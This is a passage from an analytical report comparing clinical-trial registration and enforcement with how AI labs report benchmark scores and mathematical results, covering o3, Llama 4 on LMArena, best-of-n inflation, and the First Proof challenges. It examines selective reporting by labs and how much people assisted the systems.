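In 2019, a sponsor who missed the deadline could be fined up to $12,103 a day, or $4.4 million for a year's delay. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of the FDA issuing a fine or taking any other action under the rule.

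Before it can fine a sponsor, the FDA has to send a "pre-notice" inviting the sponsor to fix the problem. If the sponsor doesn't, the FDA reviews the case and may issue a formal notice of noncompliance. The sponsor then has 30 days to act before the FDA can impose a fine. The law firm McDermott's briefing *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* adds that the government can also withhold federal grants.

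The FDA has sent pre-notices and formal notices sparingly and has apparently never imposed a fine. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026, and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties still listed eight notices and no fines. When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned for tougher enforcement, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

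The FDA became more active in 2026. In April it announced that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register (FDA, 2026). It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

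The FDA's 29.6% is lower than the 36% of trials that DeVito's team found with no results in 2019, but the two figures may not be comparable. Lawyers at King & Spalding point out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the agency didn't disclose which years its analysis covered. Delay also remains common. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took, on average, longer to appear than the one year the law allows.

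EU rules also allow fines for withholding trial results, but authorities rarely impose them, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). In France, sponsors posted results within three years for 69% of private trials that ended in 2021, but only 21% of public ones.

### When registration works

Researchers register most reliably when they can't get something they want without doing so. The journal editors' rule met this condition, but the duty to post results mostly did not, because a researcher could ignore it and still publish. The difference is visible in 1,091 trials at seven California universities, which ended between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance but had posted results on the register for only 46%, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.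 (The law didn't require results from all of them, so the 46% isn't a rate of compliance.)

People seldom post trial results when no law requires it and nothing else depends on it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials that had ended more than 13 months earlier. About 90% had no results on the American register and were not legally required to post them there, although some results may have appeared in journals or other registers.

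Companies behave differently when the FDA orders a study as part of approving a drug. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reported in July 2026 that companies completed the studies for nearly nine in ten drugs with such orders and published the great majority of the results. Those companies still depended on the FDA for permission to sell the drug. AI labs announce results on their own websites, where no editor can reject them, so a register for them would need to be tied to something else they depend on.

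Registration also needs someone whose job is to compare the entry with the report. The FDA's reviewers do this when a company applies for approval, as they did with the antidepressant trials. Journals left it to readers, and hardly any reader will spend up to seven hours checking one article. Goldacre and colleagues argue that the task would take editors less work, because they can send an apparent discrepancy back to the authors without having to prove it. The comparison also requires a single plan that is specific enough to check. For one of the COMPare trials, the team found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, two in registers and one in a protocol.

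Breaches should be penalised too, though there is less evidence on penalties because regulators have rarely used them. Sponsors know they can ignore the American deadline at almost no risk, and many do. But the threat of a fine can't be the main reason others comply. After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of posting on time compared with universities and other non-industry sponsors. The largest sponsors had about 12 times the odds of the smallest. Trials run by the US government itself had the worst record, with 31% on time. Large companies face the same unlikely fine as other sponsors, but they have staff who handle this paperwork and perhaps more to lose from bad publicity.

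Publicity is the penalty that outsiders can impose themselves. In *How to Get All Trials Reported*, Goldacre (2015) argued for regular public audits that hold individuals accountable for missing results. His group at Oxford has since built *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website that names the sponsor of every overdue trial and was still receiving updates in November 2026. Nobody has shown how much difference the site makes. The share of trials reported on time didn't rise in its first year or so, but the site may have kept that share from falling.

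## OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4: benchmark scores from versions the public did not get

Between December 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI and Meta each advertised a striking benchmark score for a version of a model that differed from the one they released. The FDA approves a drug at stated doses based on trials of that drug, so patients get roughly what researchers tested. No similar rule requires an AI lab's benchmark scores to come from the model it releases.

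### o3 in December 2024

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with results on two benchmarks. FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Earlier models had solved under 2% of them and o3 solved just over 25%, according to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). The other benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, contains visual puzzles that most people find easy. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had scored 5% on it.

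The nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI tested o3 itself, at two compute settings that OpenAI chose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 private puzzles:

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens used | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

The larger setting used about 172 times as much compute. With it, o3 solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 each. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The write-up also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles.

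The dollar figures in the table date from December 2025. At the launch, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gave a cost of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles at the smaller setting, or about $17 each, and no figure for the larger one. By spring 2025, the estimate for the smaller setting had risen to around $200 per puzzle because ARC Prize had started using the price of a more expensive model, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. ARC Prize later switched to the price of a cheaper model. The estimates changed about tenfold although nobody had rerun the test, so labs that report a cost should also report the number of tokens.

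OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test itself and explained much less. Mark Chen, its research chief, said o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The published results also included a score of about 10%. Epoch AI built the benchmark, and its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, commented under *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that Epoch didn't know what the higher score meant. It could have reflected extreme compute, tools, a better scaffold or a majority vote among several answers.

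Yet people drew conclusions from the higher number. Glazer told the post's author that he expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The author then tried o3-mini, a smaller model, and found that it couldn't solve a single recent Olympiad problem. OpenAI reported a score of 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch's own test gave it 11%. The author blamed the type of problem more than the settings, because FrontierMath problems require a number or formula and Olympiad problems require a proof.

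### The version released in April 2025

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath result for the released model, which scored about 10%. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap between this score and OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, used more inference compute, or tested o3 on an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

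The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The December version solved about a quarter of 180 problems, or 45, and the released o3 solved about a tenth of 290, or 29. If the larger set included all 180 problems, the released o3 solved at most 29 of them, compared with about 45 for the December version. Compute seems to explain much of the gap, since Glazer said that OpenAI's high scores came from far longer reasoning than users could get.

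The released o3 also did worse on ARC-AGI-1, scoring 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) says OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products and running with less compute. At high effort, it answered 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were correct. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score falls to about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because too many answers were missing, and warned that the 82% was probably inflated because o3 did better on the puzzles it finished first.

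OpenAI's announcement was like a drug trial run at a dose that never went on sale. Turner and colleagues found a related problem in newer antidepressant trials, where the remaining exaggeration disappeared once they counted only approved doses. But testing with high compute is legitimate if the lab discloses it, and anyone assessing a model's dangers needs to know the most it can do. ARC Prize's two scores were useful because its table listed the attempts and tokens behind each. The 25% score on FrontierMath came without those details. OpenAI also hadn't named a primary outcome in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have led with the 10% score if the higher one had been less impressive.

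### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark, but the public learned this only on the day of the o3 announcement. An Epoch contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch was still finalising a set of 50 for which OpenAI would see only the questions. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement.

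Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. OpenAI staff denied using them to guide o3's development. Glazer believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without an independent test. There is no public evidence that OpenAI cheated.

Several commenters pointed out that access to the test problems can help a lab even if it never trains on the answers. The lab can score each experimental version of its model and keep the changes that raise the score, which competitors without the problems can't do. Drug companies also pay for most trials of their own products, but readers of a journal article can usually see who paid.

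### Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta's case involved LMArena, a benchmark website with no answer key. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1,417, second on the LMArena leaderboard. That rating belonged to a version tuned for conversation, which Meta's announcement called "experimental". Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model, which came in 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

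LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves, and revised its policies to require fairer and more reproducible submissions.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that LMArena let some companies test several unreleased variants privately and then choose which scores to make public. The paper identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before the release of Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of LMArena's data, which could help them tune later models to voters' preferences.

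### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a model's true rating is 1,400, and chance makes each test come out ten points too high or ten points too low with equal probability. A single test is right on average. If the lab runs two tests and publishes the better one, it publishes 1,410 unless both came out low, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published rating is

¾ × 1,410 + ¼ × 1,390 = 1,405.

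With five tests the average is 1,409. Real errors can exceed ten points, so the inflation keeps growing with more tests. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of two tests is too high by 0.56σ on average, and the best of 27 by about 2σ. If σ is ten points, a lab could gain about 20 points by testing one unchanged model 27 times.

Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so some of the winner's lead would have been real. If true quality also varied with a standard deviation of ten points, the top-scoring variant of 27 would on average score 28 points above the typical one (2 × √(10² + 10²)). Half of that lead would be real, and the other half would tend to disappear when someone retested the variant.

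Publishing one of 27 results is only partly comparable to the file drawer problem in medicine. Drug companies can screen many compounds and market the best without objection because the FDA wants new trials of the compound they chose. The equivalent for LMArena would be to discard the votes used to choose the best variant and rate that variant on new ones. This would remove the selection bias even if the other variants stayed secret. If LMArena had run the new test on the model people could download, it would also have exposed the difference between that model and the version Meta had submitted.

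LMArena disputed the study's analysis. It said that it had publicly described its pre-release testing since March 2024, that any company could submit more models, and that scores for unreleased models made little sense when nobody else could try them. But it agreed to change how it chose which models to show to voters. Equal access would be fairer to small labs, but it wouldn't correct the statistical bias, because every company that tested many variants would still get an inflated score.

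### What labs reported in 2026

Labs now disclose more about their test settings. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* has 17 footnotes. In one, OpenAI says it removed a six-hour time limit from a cybersecurity test. In another, it says the scores listed for Anthropic's public Fable models on two benchmarks came from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards.

For SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, the page reports scores for both one attempt and four. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. Four attempts would have brought Sol to 96% if its attempts had been independent and all tasks equally hard, so readers need both scores to see that many of its failures were on tasks it failed repeatedly.

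The page is less helpful about effort, the setting that controls how long a model reasons. Its scores are "the maximum at any effort", which raises the best-of-n problem again. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at all six settings for a newer benchmark of interactive puzzles. With a scaffold built on OpenAI's own tools for managing long tasks, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The top score came from the third-highest setting, while the highest setting gave 98.6%. Forlini found the 98.6% figure in a draft OpenAI had sent to journalists, but OpenAI's final headline used 99.9%.

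The choice of effort added only about a point here, far less than the choice of scaffold. With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, Astra's best score was 62.7%. OpenAI's footnote mentions two changed settings, but its results table gives only the higher score. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

Some of OpenAI's numbers also changed after publication. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the listed score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, then returned to 87.8%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. That tier has only 41 private problems, going by the counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), so the ten-point drop equals four problems. Epoch had also dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems that June, which makes scores from before and after the revision hard to compare.

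Anthropic was more open about the differences between its versions. In June 2026 it launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for approved users. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line, Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3%, according to a table in R&D World (2026) drawn from Anthropic's model report. Fable scored lower because its safeguards sometimes handed a task to an older, weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers struggled to check the public version because it refused some prompts or passed them to the older model.

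According to Agentpedia, Anthropic also avoided best-of-n inflation on at least one coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, by averaging five trials. Anthropic had misstated the effort level behind Fable's best result on another test, but the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) recorded the correction two days after publication. OpenAI's model report for Astra gave less detail in places. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that it omitted the number of questions in the company's internal hallucination test, whose published result had changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day.

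## First Proof: how much people helped the systems

When a lab says its system solved a problem autonomously, it usually means nobody supplied the mathematical ideas. People may still have told the system to try again, asked it to fill in a step or picked the best of several answers. These are all forms of human assistance, which is any choice, hint, correction or selection that people make between the problem statement and the announced result. In 2026 a group of mathematicians ran two rounds of a challenge called First Proof to find out what AI systems could prove without human assistance.

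### The Olympiad medals of July 2025

The same issue had come up a few months earlier at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, the official problem statements, and no tools or internet access, like the human contestants.

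*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reproduces a comparison Tao made in response. He imagined a team leader who gives the students days instead of hours, rewords the questions, allows textbooks and the internet, or lets all six students work on a problem together. The leader might also nudge them towards promising approaches, hand in only the best of their six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if no answer is good enough. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that might not reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold with some of these changes.

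Some readers replied that most of Tao's conditions did not apply, since OpenAI had said it used the official wording and the normal time limit, without tools. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* accepts his objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing models, because nearly all school students would score zero even with most of that help. That seems right for the broad claim, since a model that wins gold with some help is still very good at Olympiad problems.

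The stated conditions didn't cover running attempts in parallel or selecting among them, though. A lab can run many copies of a model at once, so a limit of four and a half hours doesn't limit the compute. DeepMind said its model explored several solutions in parallel and had been given general hints and a collection of solved problems. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl pointed out that models often write several solutions and submit the strongest, while contestants can't work as a team to do the same. She also quoted the Olympiad's president, who said the organisation could not validate the labs' methods, how much compute they used or whether people had been involved.

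### Ten unpublished problems

The first round of First Proof began on 5 February 2026. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas (intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem). The 11 mathematicians had proved every answer in about five pages or less but had never put the proofs online. They posted encrypted copies of the proofs and released the solutions on 13 February, so a model couldn't look up an answer during the week and the organisers couldn't change one afterwards.

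The organisers did not allow a system to rely on people for any mathematical idea or for help in isolating the core of the problem. They asked participants to share complete transcripts of their exchanges with the AI, but did not require it. They had no funding, did not grade the entries formally, and warned that ten questions were too few for a benchmark.

OpenAI tried all ten problems with an unreleased model. The company initially thought six of the proofs were probably right, but it withdrew the one for Problem 2 after outside mathematicians examined it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision" of the model. Researchers sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked fruitful in an earlier attempt. They also asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts commented on them. They set up an exchange between the model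 and ChatGPT to check and format the proofs, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts.

The formatting probably added nothing to the mathematics. Suggesting a strategy is more serious, even if the model had thought of it first, because someone who understood the problem had to recognise it as promising. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, which drew on the company's first account, reported that OpenAI had not fed the model proof strategies. The two accounts may be compatible if every strategy came from the model, but anyone who read only the first would have thought the model received less help.

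OpenAI was also still training the model during the week. The model could solve Problems 9 and 10 at the start, solved Problem 6 later, and solved Problem 4 two days after that. Some of the successes may therefore reflect extra training rather than extra attempts. Readers can't tell the two apart without a log of which version tried which problem, and how often.

OpenAI called its process less clean than a proper controlled evaluation. OpenAI's researchers had not kept clear transcripts, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. A week after the deadline, OpenAI published an updated report with example prompts meant to simulate what its researchers had typed. OpenAI also described a simple automatic prompting strategy that it said would give similar results with no human help, but it had tested the strategy on only one of the proofs. That test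 is some evidence that the model didn't need help with one problem, but it doesn't show whether the model needed help with the other four.

### DeepMind's better of two runs

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a system that writes a proof, checks it and revises it until the proof passes or the system reaches a preset limit. Feng, Jung and colleagues gave it the ten problems verbatim and ran its output through a checking prompt they had fixed beforehand (*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, 2026). They did not interact with the model after that, even to ask for clarification. They published the raw prompts and outputs. They had e-mailed their solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, which rules out copying from the official answers.

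The team ran Aletheia twice, with a different underlying model each time. Outside and in-house mathematicians judged the proofs.

| Problem | Run A | Run B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question | Correct |
| 7 | Seriously flawed | Correct | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
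| 9 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Solved | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The paper's headline figure is six problems. Picking one of the two answers to each problem at random would have given 4.5 on average, so choosing between runs added about a problem and a half. Feng and colleagues write that letting experts select among many attempts offers a "potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with what the AI can do. They admit that they drew on their own expertise to choose a preferred answer for each problem, but they believe the rules did not forbid it.

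They also found the word "autonomous" hard to apply. Suppose a reviewer asks the AI to clarify a technical point, and the AI then makes its argument more rigorous. The reviewer has contributed no mathematics, and human authors get such requests all the time in peer review. But on a research problem, only an expert would know which point to ask about. OpenAI asked its model to clarify parts of its proofs, so it is unclear whether those proofs count as autonomous.

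DeepMind's account also has gaps. It gives the compute for each problem only as a multiple of what an earlier solution used, so readers can't convert it into tokens or dollars. Problem 7 needed more than ten times as much compute as the team had previously seen. The paper states that the two runs do not represent all of Google's work on First Proof, so Google may have made other attempts that outsiders never saw.

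Between them, the two companies solved about eight of the ten problems. Public models had solved two when the organisers tested them beforehand, and amateurs and mathematicians who built scaffolds around public models added only one more, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The article suggests three possible reasons for the gap: better unreleased models, better scaffolds and undisclosed help from mathematicians. DeepMind's published prompts make it unlikely that undisclosed help explains its six solutions. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the help mattered for its five.

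### The organisers run the tests themselves

After the first round, it was sometimes hard to tell the AI's work from that of mathematicians "guiding or coaxing it", according to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. For the second round, the organisers stopped relying on participants' accounts. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe running four systems on ten new problems between 28 May and 1 June 2026, on cloud servers they controlled. Each system received the problems as text and had 24 hours to work on them with no further input. The organisers then published the answers, the logs, the costs and the academic teams' code.

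First Proof recruited 30 referees, who graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Every answer went to two or three specialists in its field. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Fixing a mathematical error counted as a minor revision only if the referee was sure that a competent mathematician could do it without anyone having to check the result.

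Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one of the four systems, but the systems' individual results differ a lot. The table counts the editors' final decisions. Three of the systems were scaffolds from universities, and the fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt that OpenAI had supplied in advance.

| System | Main model | Passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
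| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

In all, 17 of the 39 answers passed. (ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. ChatGPT's answer to that problem came from a separate retry, and it passed.)

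The organisers published the cost of failures as well as successes. ProofCouncil spent $1,240 on the six problems it solved, or about $207 each. It spent another $1,945 on three problems it failed to solve, including $951 on Problem 4, which no system came close to solving. A lab that reported only its spending on solved problems would have understated the cost per solution by more than half.

The table also gives some idea of how much a scaffold helps. On the nine problems that both systems answered, ProofCouncil passed six and ChatGPT passed four, but ProofCouncil cost about 30 times as much. UCLA's scaffold passed the same number as ChatGPT and cost 41 times as much. The organisers ran each system only once, so a difference of one or two problems could be luck. Princeton's team also reported that technical faults had corrupted part of its run.

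Expert referees caught errors that a quick reader could easily have missed. For Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost identical to the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

Before the tests, the mathematicians who set the problems also had to write down how new their argument was and how hard they thought the problem would be. This form of preregistration stopped people from reassessing a problem once they knew whether AI had solved it. Richard Schwartz, who set Problem 2, wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own proof of a related conjecture. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof. Two did not cite it, and one copied parts almost line by line, including its labels. No one helped these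 systems during the test, but a large share of the ideas came from Schwartz's paper.

People also worked on the scaffolds before the test. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the ETH team tuned its system on about 30 problems that mathematicians had sent in. That seems legitimate, since the team did this before seeing the test problems and anyone can now use the tuned system on a new problem. Choosing between answers afterwards is different, because the next user would need the same expertise to repeat it.

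### What the controls left out

The organisers admitted only publicly available models because they wanted to inform working mathematicians. Using public models also let others repeat the test. But the rule excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and OpenAI was the only large company to take part. The mathematician Kevin Barreto told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see the labs' internal models tested, to learn where the frontier was. The FAS Current, a Harvard publication, reports that the organisers turned down offers to test the most advanced internal systems.

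So the evidence about the strongest models comes from the first round, which was poorly controlled, because the well-controlled second round tested weaker ones. After the first round, Abouzaid said the organisers would have to run any non-public model themselves. That might be a workable compromise. The organisers would still control prompts and retries, although other people couldn't repeat the test until the lab released the model.

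Tests like this also take a lot of experts' time. The organisers paid 30 referees to meet at Harvard for two days. In Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI solutions "a painful, thankless task". By comparison, running all four systems cost about $9,100. Each problem can also be used for only one round, since later models can find the published solution. Part of the money came from unrestricted donations by OpenAI and Anthropic, which the organisers disclosed, unlike the original arrangement over FrontierMath. They say none of it went to the editors who made the final decisions.

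For informal attempts they couldn't supervise, the organisers asked for a complete transcript that fully specified the human involvement, and for the number or cost of the tokens. A lab could supply both for an unreleased model without giving anyone access to it.

### Rating the help separately from the result

A transcript may run to hundreds of pages, so readers also need a short description of who did what. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, propose two separate ratings, partly inspired by the standard levels for self-driving cars. The first is a letter for the AI's contribution:

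- H means that people produced the core mathematics, and the AI at most helped with minor parts.
- C means that people and AI both contributed something essential.
- A means that the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

The second rating measures mathematical significance from 0 to 4. Level 0 results would suit a student exercise, and level 1 results are new but too slight for a research paper. Level 2 covers anything an ordinary research journal would publish. Level 3 is for major advances of the kind published in the top five journals, and level 4 is for landmarks such as the original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

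The DeepMind team also suggests publishing a "human-AI interaction card", a short table listing, in order, what people asked or did and what the system returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs.

One example is Erdős problem 1051, which concerns whether the sums of certain rapidly converging series are irrational. According to the card, a person entered the problem as Erdős and Graham had stated it, and Aletheia returned a correct solution. The team rates this A1, because people corrected minor inaccuracies at most and the solution was too slight for a paper. People then proved a more general version and asked Gemini Deep Think for another "meaningful, interesting generalization". It proposed one with a non-rigorous argument. The mathematicians extended the statement again, proved it and wrote a paper, which the team rates C2. A headline saying that an AI solved an Erdős problem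 and produced a research paper would suggest an A2 result.

The two ratings don't take into account how many problems the system tried. Aletheia found the solution to problem 1051 during a sweep of 700 Erdős problems that a website then listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions, and mathematicians could reach a clear verdict on 200 of them. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, and nine of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. That left four new results, two of them partial, from 700 problems. Feng and colleagues report all of this, but the solution to problem 1051 would have been rated A1 even if they had tried no other problem.

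The letter grade also depends on what counts as "essential". OpenAI's First Proof solutions might deserve an A if the model would have returned to the right strategy without the suggestion, or a C if it needed it. The lab assigns the rating itself and has an interest in an A. Feng and colleagues add that outside mathematicians may also exaggerate the AI's part in their work, because it brings publicity.

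The card is a better safeguard, since readers can check the rating against it. But the proposed minimum is to publish "at least the most important raw prompts and outputs", which lets the authors decide what was important. Their selection could easily omit failed attempts or a remark that corrected the system. The team accepts that the format won't suit every project, and human steering in an effort like the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, described below, would be hard to fit into a few lines. A lab also can't write an accurate card afterwards if it hasn't saved the exchanges, as OpenAI found in February.

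## OpenAI's 2026 collections of mathematical results: successes published without the failures

The organisers of First Proof chose the problems and set the deadline, but for most of OpenAI's other mathematical announcements, the company chose the problems, ran the model and decided which results to publish. Readers therefore depended on OpenAI to tell them what else it had tried, and it disclosed much more in October 2026 than in August.

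### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to *AI and Math State of the Art*. GPT-5 had actually found ten existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Weil deleted the post after a backlash.

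The search was useful. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026), the problems were so obscure that few people had realised they were already solved. But finding a forgotten paper is a different ability from proving a theorem. Readers could not tell from Weil's post which ability GPT-5 had shown, though one sentence on where the solutions came from would have been enough.

### What OpenAI published in August 2026

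The ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August 2026 were new mathematics. They came from an internal version of Astra, the model it launched the following month. One was the first improvement since 1978 to a major limit on how tightly equal balls can fit together in high dimensions, according to Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Another established that non-sofic groups exist. (Groups are algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and a group is sofic if simpler, finite ones can approximate it in a particular way.)

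OpenAI released a 249-page paper and, for each result, a Lean proof and what it called the model's narration of its thinking. It said people had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, while the mathematical arguments were the model's own. It also estimated the cost of the tokens.

The Lean proofs were the strongest part of the package, because anyone could run them. The narration of how the proofs came together is harder to use as evidence. According to Willison (2026), the model reconstructed it afterwards from reasoning traces that OpenAI kept private. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who had worked for years on one of the ten problems, found the account of that proof "interesting but opaque", because it presents the central idea as a leap of intuition. Readers also can't learn from an account of a successful proof how many other runs failed.

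OpenAI didn't publish its prompts. Willison wanted to see them, and pointed out that Anthropic had quoted some of its own a few days earlier, when it described spending $100,000 on tokens to look for weaknesses in cryptography. Harvey noted that OpenAI also left out the number of problems tried, the amount of human guidance and the cost of failed attempts.

The only official acknowledgement of failures came from Noam Brown, who said, as quoted by thezvi, that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success. He added, "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)," referring to seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. His remark suggests that OpenAI had tried at least one of them, but he didn't say which problems it had failed to solve.

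### What the $2,000 covered

OpenAI said that the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems" would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison, an experienced reader of such announcements, took this to mean up to $2,000 for each problem, a total up to ten times as high. Astra had no public price yet, so OpenAI based its estimate on the price of an older model, Sol.

The figure also leaves out the cost of writing the manuscripts and translating the arguments into Lean, which OpenAI's staff and the model did after the discovery. Binder estimates that an AI lab spends about $110 on average to solve an open problem and about $940 to formalise a solution in Lean. These estimates are rough and come from different sets of problems, nine for solving and 49 for formalising, but they suggest that the $2,000 covered the cheaper part of the work.

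The wording leaves a further doubt about failed runs on the same ten problems. Suppose a lab tries 100 problems and allows up to five runs on each, at $200 a run. It solves ten, on average on the third run, and gives up on the other 90 after the fifth. The lab could then report any of these figures:

| What the lab counts | Total cost | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|
| The ten successful runs | $2,000 | $200 |
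| All runs on the ten solved problems | $6,000 | $600 |
| All runs on all 100 problems | $96,000 | $9,600 |

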